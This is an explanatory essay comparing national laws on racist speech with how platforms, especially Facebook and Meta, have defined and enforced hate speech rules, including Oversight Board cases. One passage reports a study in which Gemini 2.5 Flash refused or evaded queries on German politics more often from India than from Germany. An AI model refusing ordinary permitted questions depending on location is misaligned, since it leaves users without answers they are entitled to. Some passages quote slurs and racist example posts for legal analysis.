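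Even some countries with strict laws do less than the committee expects. In 2009 Thilo Sarrazin, a former finance senator of Berlin, told a magazine that many of the city's Turks and Arabs had no productive function except selling fruit and vegetables. German prosecutors dropped the case because they saw his remarks as a contribution to public debate. The committee decided in 2013 that he had spread ideas of racial superiority and that Germany had breached the convention, though one member dissented. The committee has no power to overrule German prosecutors.

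The United States ratified ICERD in 1994 with a reservation, a formal statement that it does not accept part of a treaty. Under the reservation, which still applies, it accepts no duty to restrict speech that its constitution protects. It made a similar reservation to Article 20(2) of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which requires states to prohibit advocacy of national, racial or religious hatred that amounts to "incitement to discrimination, hostility or violence". Article 20(2) is narrower than ICERD's Article 4 because the advocate must be inciting other people to do or feel something, not just expressing hatred. The prohibition also need not be a criminal one.

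In 2012, experts convened by the UN human rights office produced the Rabat Plan of Action, which includes a six-part test for when incitement is serious enough to punish. A court should consider the social and political context, the speaker's standing, the speaker's intent, the content and form of the speech, how far it spread, and how likely it was to cause harm, including how soon. The plan is guidance and does not bind states. Under this test, a sentence calling an ethnic group vermin might be criminal when an army commander broadcasts it during riots but not when a teenager posts it to twelve followers.

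A filter that receives only the text of a post can assess its content and form but little else on the Rabat list. Adding follower counts and view numbers to a model's prompt would still leave the poster's intent uncertain.

### Incitement, hatred, harm and insult

American law makes it hardest for the state to punish a speaker. In *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), which arose from a filmed Ku Klux Klan rally, the Supreme Court held that the state may punish people for advocating lawbreaking only if they mean to produce imminent lawless action and are likely to succeed. Threats and some kinds of harassment are also punishable, but the First Amendment has no general exception for hate speech. In *Matal v. Tam* (2017), the Court struck down a ban on registering disparaging trademarks. It ruled for a member of the Slants, an Asian American rock band that had taken a slur as its name to reclaim it.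 The ruling would also protect a trademark meant as abuse.

Two European laws focus on hatred. In England and Wales, the Public Order Act 1986 makes it an offence to use threatening, abusive or insulting words if the speaker intends to stir up racial hatred or is likely to do so in the circumstances. Racist speech in polite language may therefore not be an offence. Section 130 of Germany's criminal code punishes people who incite hatred against a group, or attack others' human dignity by maliciously insulting or defaming them, in a way suited to disturbing the public peace, even if no disturbance follows. Germany also punishes Holocaust denial, and since 2021 it has separately punished sending degrading material about a group to one of its members.

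South Africa's constitution does not protect advocacy of racial hatred that amounts to "incitement to cause harm". The country's Equality Act of 2000 went further and banned "hurtful" words. In the *Qwelane* case in 2021, the Constitutional Court struck out "hurtful" because it restricted too much speech, but kept a civil ban on words that show a clear intention both to promote hatred and to be harmful or incite harm. In 2024 President Cyril Ramaphosa signed a separate law with criminal penalties. It takes effect on a date the president proclaims.

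Section 18C of Australia's Racial Discrimination Act has the lowest bar of these laws, at least on paper. It prohibits public acts that are done because of someone's race, colour or national or ethnic origin and are reasonably likely to "offend, insult, humiliate or intimidate" that person. Judges have narrowed this by requiring "profound and serious effects, not to be likened to mere slights". Section 18D exempts art, academic work, fair reporting and fair comment when they are done reasonably and in good faith. The law is civil, so a complaint goes first to the Australian Human Rights Commission for conciliation and may then go to court. In 2017 the government tried to replace "offend, insult, humiliate" with "harass", but the Senate rejected the change.

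These differences reflect disagreements about the purpose of the law as well as about racism. A legislator who wants to prevent riots will care about how likely speech is to cause violence and how soon, while one who wants members of minorities to feel like equal citizens will care about humiliation even if no violence follows. There is also a practical argument for the American view: officials who can punish contempt may use that power against the groups it was meant to protect. In an early example from 1967, a British court jailed the Black activist Michael Abdul Malik, known as Michael X, for twelve months under the country's new race relations law for stirring up hatred against white people.

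### Whom the laws protect

The British law treats attacks on any racial group alike, as do the texts of Australia's section 18C and South Africa's Equality Act. In 2018 a South African court ruled that Velaphi Khumalo, a Black government employee, had committed hate speech by posting on Facebook that the country should be cleansed of white people and that they should be treated as Hitler treated the Jews. The court held that white South Africans' history of domination did not excuse him.

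A neutrally worded law can still protect groups unequally. Germany's Section 130 protects "sections of the population", and in 2017 prosecutors in Hamburg declined to charge a man who had called Germans a race of mongrels. They reasoned that Germans make up the population as a whole and so aren't a distinct section of it. This left a majority without the protection a minority would have had, though the reasoning didn't rest on a theory of power.

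India has both a law that applies equally to all groups and one that protects only some. Section 196 of the criminal code that took effect in July 2024 punishes anyone who promotes enmity between groups on grounds including religion, race, language and caste, whichever group they belong to. The Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes (Prevention of Atrocities) Act of 1989 protects tribal peoples and the communities at the bottom of the caste order, including Dalits, whom others once called "untouchables". A person from outside these communities commits a crime by abusing a member by caste name within public view, but a Dalit who insults a Brahmin, a member of the traditional priestly caste, doesn't break this law.

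India's Supreme Court limited the 1989 act in 2024, in a case about a YouTube video. It held that insulting someone who happens to belong to a protected caste is not enough, and that the insult must concern their caste identity. (The ICERD committee has held since 2002 that "descent" in the treaty includes caste. The Indian government disagrees, so whether casteism is racial discrimination in international law is itself in dispute.)

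Suppose someone posts, "Black people are thieves by nature. Don't rent to them." The post insults a group and calls for discrimination but not for violence. The table shows how each country's law would probably treat it, with Dalits and Brahmins replacing Black and white people in the example for India. These entries are inferences from the rules, and prosecutors and courts would also weigh the circumstances.

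| Country | What the main rule requires | The post | The same post about the dominant group |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Intended, imminent and likely lawless action, or a threat | Lawful | Lawful |
| Germany | Incitement to hatred, or an attack on dignity, suited to disturbing the peace | Probably criminal | Doubtful if it is about Germans in general |
| United Kingdom (England and Wales) | Threatening, abusive or insulting words, with hatred intended or likely | Arguable, and dependent on context | The same on paper |
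| Australia | Public conduct likely to offend or insult, because of race | Probably unlawful, but not under criminal law | The same on paper, though judges may find the effect less serious |
| South Africa | A clear intention to harm or incite harm, and to promote hatred | Probably unlawful | The same rule, with history as context |
| India | Promoting enmity between groups, or ill will against a protected caste | Probably criminal under both laws | Possibly criminal under the general law only |
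| Brazil | Inciting racial discrimination or prejudice | Probably criminal, with a heavier penalty online | Doubtful since a 2025 ruling on personal insults |

To comply with all seven laws with a single rule, a platform would have to remove the post everywhere, including in the United States, where the Constitution bars the government from punishing the writer for it. If the platform removed only what every country bans, the post would stay up in Berlin and São Paulo, where it is illegal.

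### Brazil and the United States in 2025

Within four months of each other, two courts addressed whether laws against racist speech protect majorities as well as minorities. The Brazilian case began with a quarrel over unpaid work in the north-eastern state of Alagoas. A Black man called a white man an "escravista cabeça branca europeia", roughly a white-headed European slaver, and prosecutors charged him with racial insult. Article 2-A of Brazil's racism law, which doesn't mention minorities, sets a prison sentence of two to five years for insulting someone because of race, colour, ethnicity or national origin.

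On 4 February 2025, a panel of Brazil's Superior Court of Justice unanimously ruled that the crime does not cover insults to white people for their skin colour (Richter, 2025, *STJ rejeita tese do racismo reverso de pessoas negras contra brancas*). To derive this asymmetric rule from a neutral article, Og Fernandes, the judge who wrote the leading opinion, relied on Article 20-C, a guide to interpretation that Congress added in 2023. Under that article, judges are to treat conduct as discriminatory if it humiliates or frightens a person or "minority groups" in a way that other groups would not usually face because of colour, ethnicity, religion or origin.

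*A aplicação do conceito de racismo reverso no Habeas Corpus 929002/AL* (Lôbo and Cardoso, 2025) quotes his explanation that "minority" refers to groups that lack equal representation in positions of power, often face discrimination, including from the state, and have less access in practice to full citizenship, even if they are the numerical majority. That qualification matters in Brazil because Black and mixed-race people made up about 55% of the population in the 2022 census, so a definition based only on numbers would have made white people the minority.

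Fernandes supported this reading with an 1890 decree that opened Brazil to immigrants who were fit for work but excluded indigenous people from Asia and Africa, and with figures showing that Black Brazilians have less schooling, live shorter lives and hold fewer senior jobs. He also cited a protocol in which the National Council of Justice, which oversees Brazil's courts, asks judges to consider the actual circumstances of Black Brazilians when they interpret the law. On this reasoning, the crime exists to fight a particular structure of domination, so a court that ignores that structure misinterprets the crime.

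The idea was already established in Brazil's highest court, the Supreme Federal Tribunal (STF). Its ruling in *HC 154.248*, which treated racial insult as a form of racism, includes a passage describing structural racism as a system that need not come from hatred or conscious prejudice. In June 2024, the federal public defender's office (DPU) had also argued that courts should not accept "reverse racism" as a legal thesis in the Alagoas case.

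Lôbo and Cardoso give the strongest practical reason for the ruling. They argue that a prosecutor who applies the law without regard to history can turn "the historical victim into the aggressor", and that a supposedly neutral justice system already treats Black people more harshly. They note that 69.1% of Brazilian prisoners in 2023 were Black. That figure alone doesn't show how much of the disparity is due to bias rather than poverty or differences in offending, but a defendant has good reason to worry about a vaguely worded crime if he thinks prosecutors will use it mainly against people like him.

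The ruling's weak point is the wording of Article 20-C, which refers to "a person" as well as to minority groups and so gives a white complainant some basis for saying that it covers him too. Brazilian critics of the ruling also argue that the constitution rejects racial prejudice without exception. White victims keep some protection because, according to Richter, the ordinary crime of insult applies instead. Its penalty is one to six months' detention or a fine. This outcome resembles Blum's view that insults to white people are wrong but usually less serious, although Blum would still call some of them racist.

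The ruling decided one man's petition and does not formally bind other courts. Lôbo and Cardoso mention a federal judge in Goiânia who had earlier rejected a similar charge, and say that judges do not always take this view. *Racismo e Injúria Racial Praticados nas Redes Sociais*, by Faculdade Baiana de Direito, Jusbrasil and PNUD, maps Brazilian judgments on racist posts, but it covers only cases with Black victims, so it can't show how often white complainants had succeeded.

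The American case, *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services*, was about sexual orientation in employment, not racist speech. Marlean Ames, a heterosexual woman, applied for a management job at a state agency, which gave the job to a lesbian. Her supervisors also removed her from her existing post and hired a gay man to fill it. She sued under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which bans employment discrimination on grounds including race and sex.

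A worker who sues under Title VII without direct evidence of bias normally starts by showing that she applied for a job she was qualified for and that the circumstances of her rejection suggest discrimination. This is fairly easy to show, and the employer must then give another reason for rejecting her. The federal appeals court for Ohio made this first step harder for members of majorities by also requiring them to show "background circumstances" suggesting that theirs was "that unusual employer who discriminates against the majority". Ames lost because she hadn't shown such circumstances.

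On 5 June 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously rejected the extra requirement. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson's opinion, which appears in abridged form in Rieders Travis' *Civil Rights*, rests on the statute's protection of "any individual". She wrote that Congress gave every individual the same protection and so left courts no room to set special requirements for majority-group plaintiffs alone. A serious argument for the requirement was that, if employers discriminate against majorities much less often than against minorities, the same rejection is weaker evidence of bias when a majority worker complains.

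The opinion interprets a statute and does not offer a general theory of racism. But a *Harvard Law Review* comment, *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), reads it as reaffirming "a colorblind, anticlassification vision of equal protection", in which sorting people by race is wrong in itself. The rival view is that equality law exists to end the subordination of particular groups, which is roughly how Fernandes read Brazil's law. The Congressional Research Service's *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2026) reports that some observers see the case as another step in the Court's long move away from that view. It adds that a statute restoring the extra burden might be unconstitutional.

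Ames has not yet proved that anyone discriminated against her. The U.S. Supreme Court's docket for *No. 23-1039* shows that the justices set aside the lower court's judgment and sent the case back. The Congressional Research Service notes that judges may still consider background circumstances, and that the ruling doesn't make claims like hers more likely to succeed at trial.

Neither decision sets rules for how platforms moderate content. Insults to people of any race were already lawful in the United States, and Ames did not change that. But a company that wanted a legal model for either a symmetric or an asymmetric rule could now cite a unanimous court decision.

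### From the statute book to the filter

Few platforms wait for a court to rule on a post before removing it. Under the most common legal mechanism, notice and takedown, a platform is not liable for a user's unlawful post until it learns of it, and must then act quickly. The EU's Digital Services Act, which has applied to nearly all online platforms since February 2024, works this way. The Act does not define racist speech. It counts content as illegal if it breaks EU law or the law of a member state, so the German and French definitions both help determine what is illegal. A 2008 EU decision requires member states to punish public incitement to racial hatred or violence, but lets them punish only speech that is threatening, abusive or insulting, or likely to disturb public order.

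Countries differ on whose notice can make a platform responsible for illegal posts. In the EU, a sufficiently precise complaint from an ordinary user can be enough. India's Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that a platform has to act only after a court order or a government notification. Brazil's Supreme Federal Tribunal decided in June 2025 that platforms must act against some serious crimes, including incitement to racial discrimination, without waiting for a court order, and can be liable if they fail systematically. In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 gives platforms broad immunity for most posts they leave up and for those they choose to remove.

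Newer laws also regulate the moderation system itself. The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to explain removals to users, disclose their use of automation, and involve people in decisions on complaints. Platforms with over 45 million monthly users in the EU must also assess and reduce the risks their services create, including the spread of illegal content and threats to free expression. Fines can reach 6% of worldwide turnover. The first fine, €120 million against X in December 2025, concerned misleading verification badges, advertising records and researchers' access to data, not hate speech.

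Britain's Online Safety Act has required platforms to protect users from illegal content since March 2025, and stirring up racial hatred is among its priority offences. The regulator, Ofcom, can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Because a filter can't hear the author of a post explain what they meant, as a jury can, platforms must treat a post as illegal when they have "reasonable grounds to infer" every element of the offence, including intent, and no such grounds to infer a defence. This is a lower standard than proof beyond reasonable doubt, so a platform may have to remove a post even if no court would convict its author.

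Penalties can also change the threshold at which a filter acts. A platform that cares only about its own costs will weigh missed unlawful posts against wrongful removals by what each costs the company, not by the harm each does. If fines make a miss nine times as costly as a wrongful removal, the threshold falls to a 0.1 probability that a post is unlawful, and the filter starts to remove posts that are probably lawful. European and British regulators weaken this incentive by mostly punishing failures of the system rather than single mistakes. The EU also requires platforms to explain removals and hear appeals, which raises the cost of removing too much.

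Where laws conflict, a platform can hide a post in one country and leave it visible elsewhere. Twitter first did this in October 2012, when it withheld a banned neo-Nazi group's account from users in Germany. The method lets each country keep its own law, but users can evade it by disguising their location. Repressive governments can use it as easily as democratic ones. It also does little for people whose national law protects them poorly.

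Country blocking requires a filter to identify which legal rule applies, and LLMs may add geographical differences that nobody chose. In *There is No War in Ba Sing Se*, Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues sent 1,118 sensitive queries to 15 models through internet connections in 12 countries. Gemini 2.5 Flash refused or evaded queries containing statements about German politics about 45% more often, in relative terms, when they were sent from India than from Germany. The study tested how chatbots answer rather than how they judge posts, and the comparison does not establish that local law caused the difference. But a platform that uses such a model would be wise to check whether its verdicts vary with the server's location.

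Sometimes one country's law affects users everywhere. In 2000 a French court ordered Yahoo to stop people in France from reaching auctions of Nazi memorabilia. Yahoo fought the order in American courts, but in early 2001 it banned such items from its auctions for all users, saying the choice was its own. In a 2019 defamation case against Facebook, the EU's highest court held that EU law does not prevent a national court from ordering a platform to remove a post worldwide. It held that such an order may also cover essentially identical posts that automated tools can find.

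Companies tend to adopt the strictest large market's standard everywhere because running several is expensive, which the legal scholar Anu Bradford calls the "Brussels effect". European pressure on hate speech can also spread through companies' own rules. Under a 2016 code of conduct agreed with the European Commission, Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube checked reported posts against their own rules first and against national law only where necessary. A post that breaks a company's rules usually disappears worldwide. European pressure to remove more could therefore affect an American reader without any European law applying to her, and the company would record the removal as an ordinary breach of its terms. An expanded version of the code became part of the Digital Services Act framework in January 2025, with a commitment to review at least two-thirds of hate speech notices within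 24 hours.

The EU's influence on platforms' global rules has limits. Platforms can block posts in individual countries, so separate standards are much cheaper to run for posts than for, say, the design of a phone. Platforms also have commercial reasons to ban racial abuse whatever the EU does, because advertisers and many users dislike it, so it is hard to know how much of any global rule is due to the EU.

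### Pressure from Washington

American officials increasingly press platforms to moderate less, but the First Amendment limits what they can order. *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) arose from Florida and Texas laws against moderation that state officials regarded as biased. The Supreme Court said that a platform makes protected expressive choices when it decides what to include in a feed, and sent both cases back to lower courts. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), it held unanimously that officials may not coerce private companies into suppressing speech on their behalf. Officials may still persuade companies, but persuasion is hard to distinguish from coercion when the same government also regulates the companies and buys from them.

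On 23 July 2025, President Trump signed the order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which allows federal agencies to buy only LLMs that follow two principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". The order treats diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) as an ideology that threatens reliable AI. Its description of DEI includes distorting facts about race, manipulating racial representation in a model's output, and incorporating concepts such as critical race theory, "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism".

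The complaint behind the order had a real basis. The order mentions a model that changed the race of historical figures, including the Pope and the Vikings, when users asked for pictures of them. The developer had evidently built in a view about racial representation and applied it where it made the pictures inaccurate. A government can reasonably refuse to pay for a model that does this.

But the order adopts one position on what racism is and presents it as neutral. A model that explained racism only as personal ill will, as Garcia does, would probably draw no objection. One that relied on Carmichael and Hamilton's institutional account could count as ideologically biased, although that account is a recognised position in the same debate and Brazilian courts treat structural racism as an established fact. Someone who thinks the institutional account is mistaken may welcome this result,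 but would need to defend it as a judgement about racism.

The order bars developers from deliberately encoding partisan or ideological judgements in a model's output unless the user prompts those judgements or can readily see them. An agency could therefore supply its own policy prompt with an institutional definition of racism. Vendors can meet part of their obligations by disclosing information such as a model's instructions and specifications. In December 2025 the White House budget office told agencies how to write the principles into contracts and gave them until March 2026 to update their purchasing policies.

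None of this binds a social network's filter directly. It could still affect one, because platforms build filters on general models, and a developer may not want to train one model for the government and another for everyone else. The largest customer would then influence the definition of racist speech much as the strictest market does, and perhaps less visibly, because the influence would be in the model's training rather than in a published rule.

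The US government has also acted against people who support European regulation. In December 2025 the State Department barred five Europeans from entering the country, accusing them of pressing American platforms to censor Americans. They included Thierry Breton, the former EU commissioner who had championed the Digital Services Act, and leaders of groups that campaign against online hate. American companies that remove more content to avoid fines in Europe now risk political retaliation at home.

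## How have platforms defined racial hate, and what happens when a local custom meets a global rule?

A racist post usually disappears from a social network because it breaks the company's own rules, which often ban more than the law does. The company applies those rules almost everywhere, so a few employees in California can decide whether a Dutch parent may share a video of a children's festival. Meta's rule has the best-documented history, largely because employees have leaked so much of it. (The company's name was Facebook until October 2021.)

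### White men and Black children

At first Facebook barely had a definition of racial hate. Dave Willner, who joined its content team in 2008, found a one-page list of forbidden material, such as nudity and Hitler, that ended with an instruction to "take down anything else that makes you feel uncomfortable". By the time he left in 2013, he had overseen a 15,000-word rulebook. Jud Hoffman, then his boss, said the team had relied on John Stuart Mill's principle that power may be used to restrain people only to prevent harm to others, but had found that counting only physical harm wasn't enough.

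Facebook's terms of service prohibited "hate speech" by 2013, but the company kept its detailed rules secret until 2018, according to The Future of Free Speech (2023), a research project that traced the wording. *Facebook's secret censorship rules protect white men from hate speech* (Angwin and Grassegger, 2017), an investigation for the news organisation ProPublica, drew on leaked training documents. In one slide, reviewers had to pick which of three groups the company protected, and the correct answer was white men rather than female drivers or Black children.

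Facebook had a list of protected traits, including race, sex, religious affiliation and national origin. Reviewers protected a group only if every trait that defined it was on the list.

| Group | Its traits | Traits on the list | Protected? |
|---|---|---|---|
| White men | Race, sex | Both | Yes |
| Black children | Race, age | Race only | No |
| Female drivers | Sex, driving | Sex only | No |
| "Radicalized" Muslims | Religion, extremism | Religion only | No |

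The rule protected a group only if every trait used to describe it was protected, so an extra trait could remove protection but never create it. A user who called for violence against Black people broke the rule, but one who called for violence against Black children or Black drivers might not have.

In 2017, after a terrorist attack in London, US congressman Clay Higgins wrote "Kill them all" about "radicalized" Muslims. Facebook's reviewers left the post up because it targeted only a subset of Muslims. Didi Delgado, a Black Lives Matter activist, wrote, "All white people are racist." Facebook deleted her post and disabled her account for seven days because she had attacked a whole race.

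There is a reasonable case for treating subsets differently. If every group with a racial component had full protection, nobody could write that white supremacists are contemptible. People choose their beliefs and, mostly, their jobs, so insulting those is different from insulting their race. But Facebook treated every unlisted trait this way, including childhood. Nobody seems to have meant to leave Black children unprotected. Someone familiar with the decision told Angwin and Grassegger that subgroups such as "female drivers" hadn't seemed especially sensitive, and that the default was to allow speech.

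The slide also combines two separate choices. Black children lost protection because age was not on the list of protected characteristics, as ProPublica noted in a later article, while white men kept it because Facebook treated all races and both sexes alike. Facebook has since changed only the first choice, and now protects age when a user mentions it together with another protected characteristic.

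A more basic dispute was whether the rules should treat all races alike. Danielle Citron, an American law professor, objected that colour-blind rules protect "the people who least need it". Monika Bickert, who ran Facebook's policy team, replied that the company wanted consistent standards worldwide, and admitted that the outcomes were not always perfect. Her reply has some merit, because a company with one global rule can't easily say which race is dominant. Facebook also avoided country-specific rules where it could, because friends in different countries would otherwise see different parts of the same conversation.

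Reviewers sometimes misapplied even the symmetric rule. Leslie Mac, who ran a service for supporters of Black liberation, wrote that white people's silence about public racism "is violence". Facebook locked her out of her account, although the post doesn't seem to have broken any rule. It restored the account only after the news site TechCrunch wrote about her. Mac concluded that publicity got mistakes corrected.

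### Changes to enforcement and the ban on blackface

In 2020 Facebook kept its symmetric rule but stopped enforcing it equally for all groups. *Facebook will start policing anti-Black hate speech more aggressively than anti-White comments* (Dwoskin, Tiku and Kelly, 2020) described the change from internal documents. Since mid-2019 the company's software had deleted some hate speech without human review. During the protests over the killing of George Floyd in June 2020, an employee posted an internal chart of the derogatory terms that the software removed most often. The top three were "white trash", a gay slur and "cracker". Slurs against Black people, Jews and transgender people ranked lower, though few people would say they were rarer or less harmful.

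That October, engineers told a small group of colleagues that they had begun to score attacks by how harmful people considered them. "Gay people are disgusting" now had a higher priority than "Men are pigs". Contempt for "Whites", "men" and "Americans" became "low-sensitivity", which meant that the software no longer deleted it automatically and so removed roughly 10,000 fewer posts a day. Such posts still counted as hate speech, and users could report them.

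Blum's reasoning would support lighter penalties for insults to white people. Facebook instead changed which insults its software looked for, without changing its published rule. A white user who read that rule would reasonably have expected the same protection as everyone else. Someone who favours treating racial groups differently could also object, since a company that believes history matters could say so openly and defend that position.

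A Facebook spokeswoman, Sally Aldous, said that hate speech against underrepresented groups can do the most harm, and that users and experts had told the company so. Facebook also had commercial reasons. Internal research in 2017 found that Black and Hispanic users were the most engaged on the site, and executives worried that Black users might leave for Twitter or Snapchat. In July 2020 advertisers organised a boycott over civil rights. Auditors hired by the company had already found that it was removing posts in which people spoke out against discrimination.

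Arisha Hatch of the civil rights group Color of Change welcomed an approach that "takes power and historical dynamics into account". Some Black users noticed little improvement. In November 2020 Instagram removed a man's request that his followers "Thank a Black woman for saving our country". Lace Watkins, who ran an anti-racism page with 10,000 members, had learned to type "wipipo" for "white people" because the software often deleted her posts otherwise. A later report by Dwoskin, Tiku and Timberg mentions an internal document in which the company predicted that "conservative partners" would oppose a fix that researchers had proposed.

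In August 2020, after consulting more than 60 outside experts and groups, Facebook also changed the text of the rule to ban caricatures of Black people in the form of blackface. The company explained in *Oversight Board Selects Case on Depiction of Zwarte Piet* (2021) that white performers in the United States once used blackface to portray Black people as lazy, ignorant and prone to thievery. Reviewers do not need to ask what the user intended. They treat any blackface as an attack unless the user clearly posted it to condemn or raise awareness of the practice.

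The rule Facebook published in June 2021 drew on two ideas about racism. It defined hate speech generally as an attack on people for their race, whichever race that was. It also banned "harmful stereotypes", meaning dehumanising comparisons historically used against specific groups. A caricature of a white person would fall under this ban only if it had a similar history, so the ban in practice covers some races more than others, although it names no dominant group.

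### The rewrite of January 2025

On 7 January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg announced that Meta would lift restrictions on subjects such as immigration and gender, calling the restrictions "out of touch with mainstream discourse". The company renamed its hate speech rule "Hateful Conduct", and the new text expressly allowed "allegations of mental illness or abnormality" based on gender or sexual orientation. Training material leaked to the Intercept gave "Mexican immigrants are trash!" as an example of an acceptable post. Meta protects Mexicans as a nationality but protects immigrants only from the most severe attacks, so the word "immigrants" apparently weakened the protection, much as "children" had in 2017.

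Facebook had treated migrants as a special case for years. After many Syrians fled to Europe, it gave them a "quasi-protected" status, under which users could call them "filthy" but not "filth".

Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, defended the 2025 changes by arguing that people should be able to say on its platforms what they can say on television or in Congress. He also estimated that one or two in every ten removals the company made in December 2024 may have been mistakes. Both points deserve weight, particularly since Black users had complained for years about wrongful removals. But Congress is an odd standard for a rule that also applies to posts in Brazil and India. In April 2025 the Oversight Board criticised the company for announcing the changes "hastily" and without saying whether it had studied their effects on human rights.

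Meta kept its explicit bans on blackface and on comparing Black people to apes, but its enforcement changed more than the rule did. According to the Oversight Board's *Emojis Targeting Black People* (2026), Meta said its software previously found and removed violations without needing a report. The software can still detect possible hateful conduct, but Meta now generally removes it only after a user or partner organisation reports it, except in countries in crisis and for some high-risk trends.

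This gives the people who file reports a lot of influence. Nobody is likely to report a racist joke in a group where everyone finds it funny, but a group of Black women who discuss racism may get many reports from people who resent the discussion. In 2020, Tamela Gordon, who ran such a group, complained that members were "constantly getting reported".

### Comparing nine platforms

Simon Karg's website *Would it stay up?* compares the hate speech rules of nine platforms from 2022 to 2026. He took the texts from the Platform Governance Archive, a record of platforms' rules that HIIG, a German research institute, helps to publish. Karg counts a new version only when a platform changed what it prohibits or allows. He lists 29 versions, nine of them starting versions, so the platforms made 20 such changes in about four years.

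Truth Social has no rule on hate, so Karg uses the platform's full guidelines instead. X, TikTok, LinkedIn and Truth Social list measures milder than removal, such as labeling a post or reducing its distribution. A post on those platforms can therefore count as objectionable and still stay up.

Visitors can choose a test statement or type their own, then see how CoPE, Zentropi's policy-reading model, applies each version of the rule. The test statements include attacks on men, to check whether a rule is symmetric, and attacks on Dalits, to check whether it covers caste. Karg gives the model the platform's own sentences but leaves out passages on the rule's purpose and enforcement. Because he keeps the statement the same, any change in the verdict comes from the change in the rule.

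The verdicts come from one model, CoPE, applying written rules, and don't record what any platform removed. Karg marks verdicts with under 65% confidence as borderline, but some high-confidence verdicts are also wrong. Snapchat's rule covers anything that "demeans, defames, or promotes discrimination" because of traits that include someone's religion and immigration status. Karg wrote one test statement that only criticised immigration policy, as an example of something that should stay up. CoPE classified it as a violation under three versions of Snapchat's rule, and under TikTok's 2023 rule with 73% confidence. Snapchat's own reviewers may well read the rule more narrowly. But its wording doesn't clearly separate an attack on immigrants from criticism of immigration policy, and a company that gave the same text to an LLM filter could get the same result.

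Reddit was unusually open about having an asymmetric rule. In June 2020 it banned hate based on identity but said the rule did not protect groups "in the majority". Critics pointed out that women are a majority in many countries, and Reddit has since dropped the phrase. Brazil's judges later had the same difficulty with the word "minority".

### The Oversight Board

Facebook set up the Oversight Board to hear appeals, and the Board took its first cases in late 2020. Its members include lawyers, journalists and former politicians from many countries. Facebook chose the first four co-chairs, who then helped choose the others. The company pays for the Board through a trust, which is supposed to keep Facebook from cutting off the money over a ruling it dislikes. Facebook put $130 million into the trust in 2019 and in 2022 promised another $150 million.

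A user who has lost an appeal within Meta can ask the Oversight Board to take the case, and Meta can refer cases itself. The Board accepts very few cases. A panel of five members prepares each decision, and a majority of the Board must approve it. The panel considers Meta's rules and stated values, as well as international human rights standards. Those standards bind states, but Meta has promised to respect them. The panel asks whether a restriction is clear, whether it has a legitimate aim, and whether it is necessary and proportionate.

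Meta must obey the Board's decision on a specific post, so the Board can order it to restore one Dutch family's video. Meta also acts on identical posts in the same context when it thinks this is technically practical. The Board can only recommend changes to a filter or to a rule such as the ban on blackface, though Meta must reply publicly within 60 days.

### Zwarte Piet

In early December Dutch families celebrate Sinterklaas, a bishop who brings children presents with the help of Zwarte Piet, or Black Pete. White people have traditionally played Piet in black face paint and an Afro wig. On 5 December 2020 a Facebook user in the Netherlands posted a 17-second video of a small child meeting Sinterklaas and two Piets, one of whom put a hat on the child's head. The caption included the words "happy child!" The video had fewer than 1,000 views. After one user reported it, Facebook removed it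 under a ban on blackface that it had introduced four months earlier.

The user who posted the video told the Board that it was meant for their child and that "the color does not matter". Facebook replied that Piet is a servile and clumsy figure whose exaggerated features present Black people as inferior and even subhuman. It thought such portrayals do extreme harm even if the user intends none.

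In *Depiction of Zwarte Piet* (2021), a divided Oversight Board upheld the removal. All the members accepted that many Dutch people enjoy the custom without apparent racist intent. The majority thought this could not be decisive, because degrading caricatures accumulate and make discrimination seem normal. They cited the Dutch Ombudsman for Children's finding that Piet can contribute to the bullying and exclusion of Black children, and reports that some of these children were afraid to go to school during the festival. A UN committee had found that many people of African descent experience Piet as a vestige of slavery.

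The majority also reasoned that investigating each user's intention across so many posts would make enforcement very uncertain, and that a warning label would do little about the cumulative effect. Users could still share videos of Piet without blackface, a version that a growing number of Dutch organisations had already adopted.

The minority saw no evidence precise enough to link this video to those harms. They worried that "cumulative harm" is hard to distinguish from many people being offended, and the whole Board agreed that preventing offence is not a legitimate reason to restrict speech. They thought accusing well-meaning parents of "hate speech" was confusing and likely to undermine efforts to explain the rule. They also feared that Facebook could "distort or even supplant" a debate that Dutch people were having among themselves.

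The minority has the better argument about the evidence on this video. The Ombudsman's finding concerns the custom as a whole, to which a private clip with a few hundred viewers adds very little. But the majority could reply that almost no single post would pass the minority's test, so harm from thousands of small contributions would never count. The two sides disagree mainly about whether a company may restrict one person's speech because of what many similar posts do together, and more research on Piet would only partly settle that.

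Facebook's global rule supported one side of an existing Dutch argument, since many Black Dutch people had opposed Piet for years. The case can also be seen partly as a conflict between a Dutch custom and an American rule. Facebook justified its ban partly with the history of American minstrel shows, and the Board's minority complained that the company had said too little about whom it consulted in countries that celebrate Sinterklaas. Of the 22 public comments the Board received, 15 came from the United States and Canada. Even the Board thought that international law would not let the Dutch state ban blackface in general, so Facebook imposed a ban that the Dutch parliament probably couldn't.

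### A slur in South Africa

Facebook's rule on slurs takes more account of local meanings. The company bans slurs everywhere but keeps a separate, confidential list for each "market". In May 2021 a user whose profile picture showed a Black person posted about inequality in South Africa. The post argued that poverty and landlessness among Black people had grown since 1994, and mocked Black people who thought that living and studying alongside whites made them "deputy-white". It ended by calling such readers several names, including a "clever black", an American slur and "a good k***ir" in Afrikaans. The last word, which the Board partly blanks out, is widely regarded as South Africa's worst racial insult. Facebook removed the post after about a day.

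In the Oversight Board's *South Africa slurs*, published in September 2021, a user said that their post had encouraged members of a group to examine their own attitudes. Facebook allows people to use slurs about themselves or in an empowering way, but it argued that the user had done neither and that Black South Africans have never reclaimed the Afrikaans word. The majority of the Board agreed with Facebook, pointing to the repeated "you", which separated the writer from the people under attack.

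A few members thought the exception should have applied, since the post criticised privileged members of the group that the slur targets. They had a point, because a reader who knows the word's history could see its use here as an accusation that some Black people still accept the place apartheid gave them. The majority answered that the user could have made the same political argument without the country's most hurtful word, which is true, but much political satire could also make its argument without offensive words.

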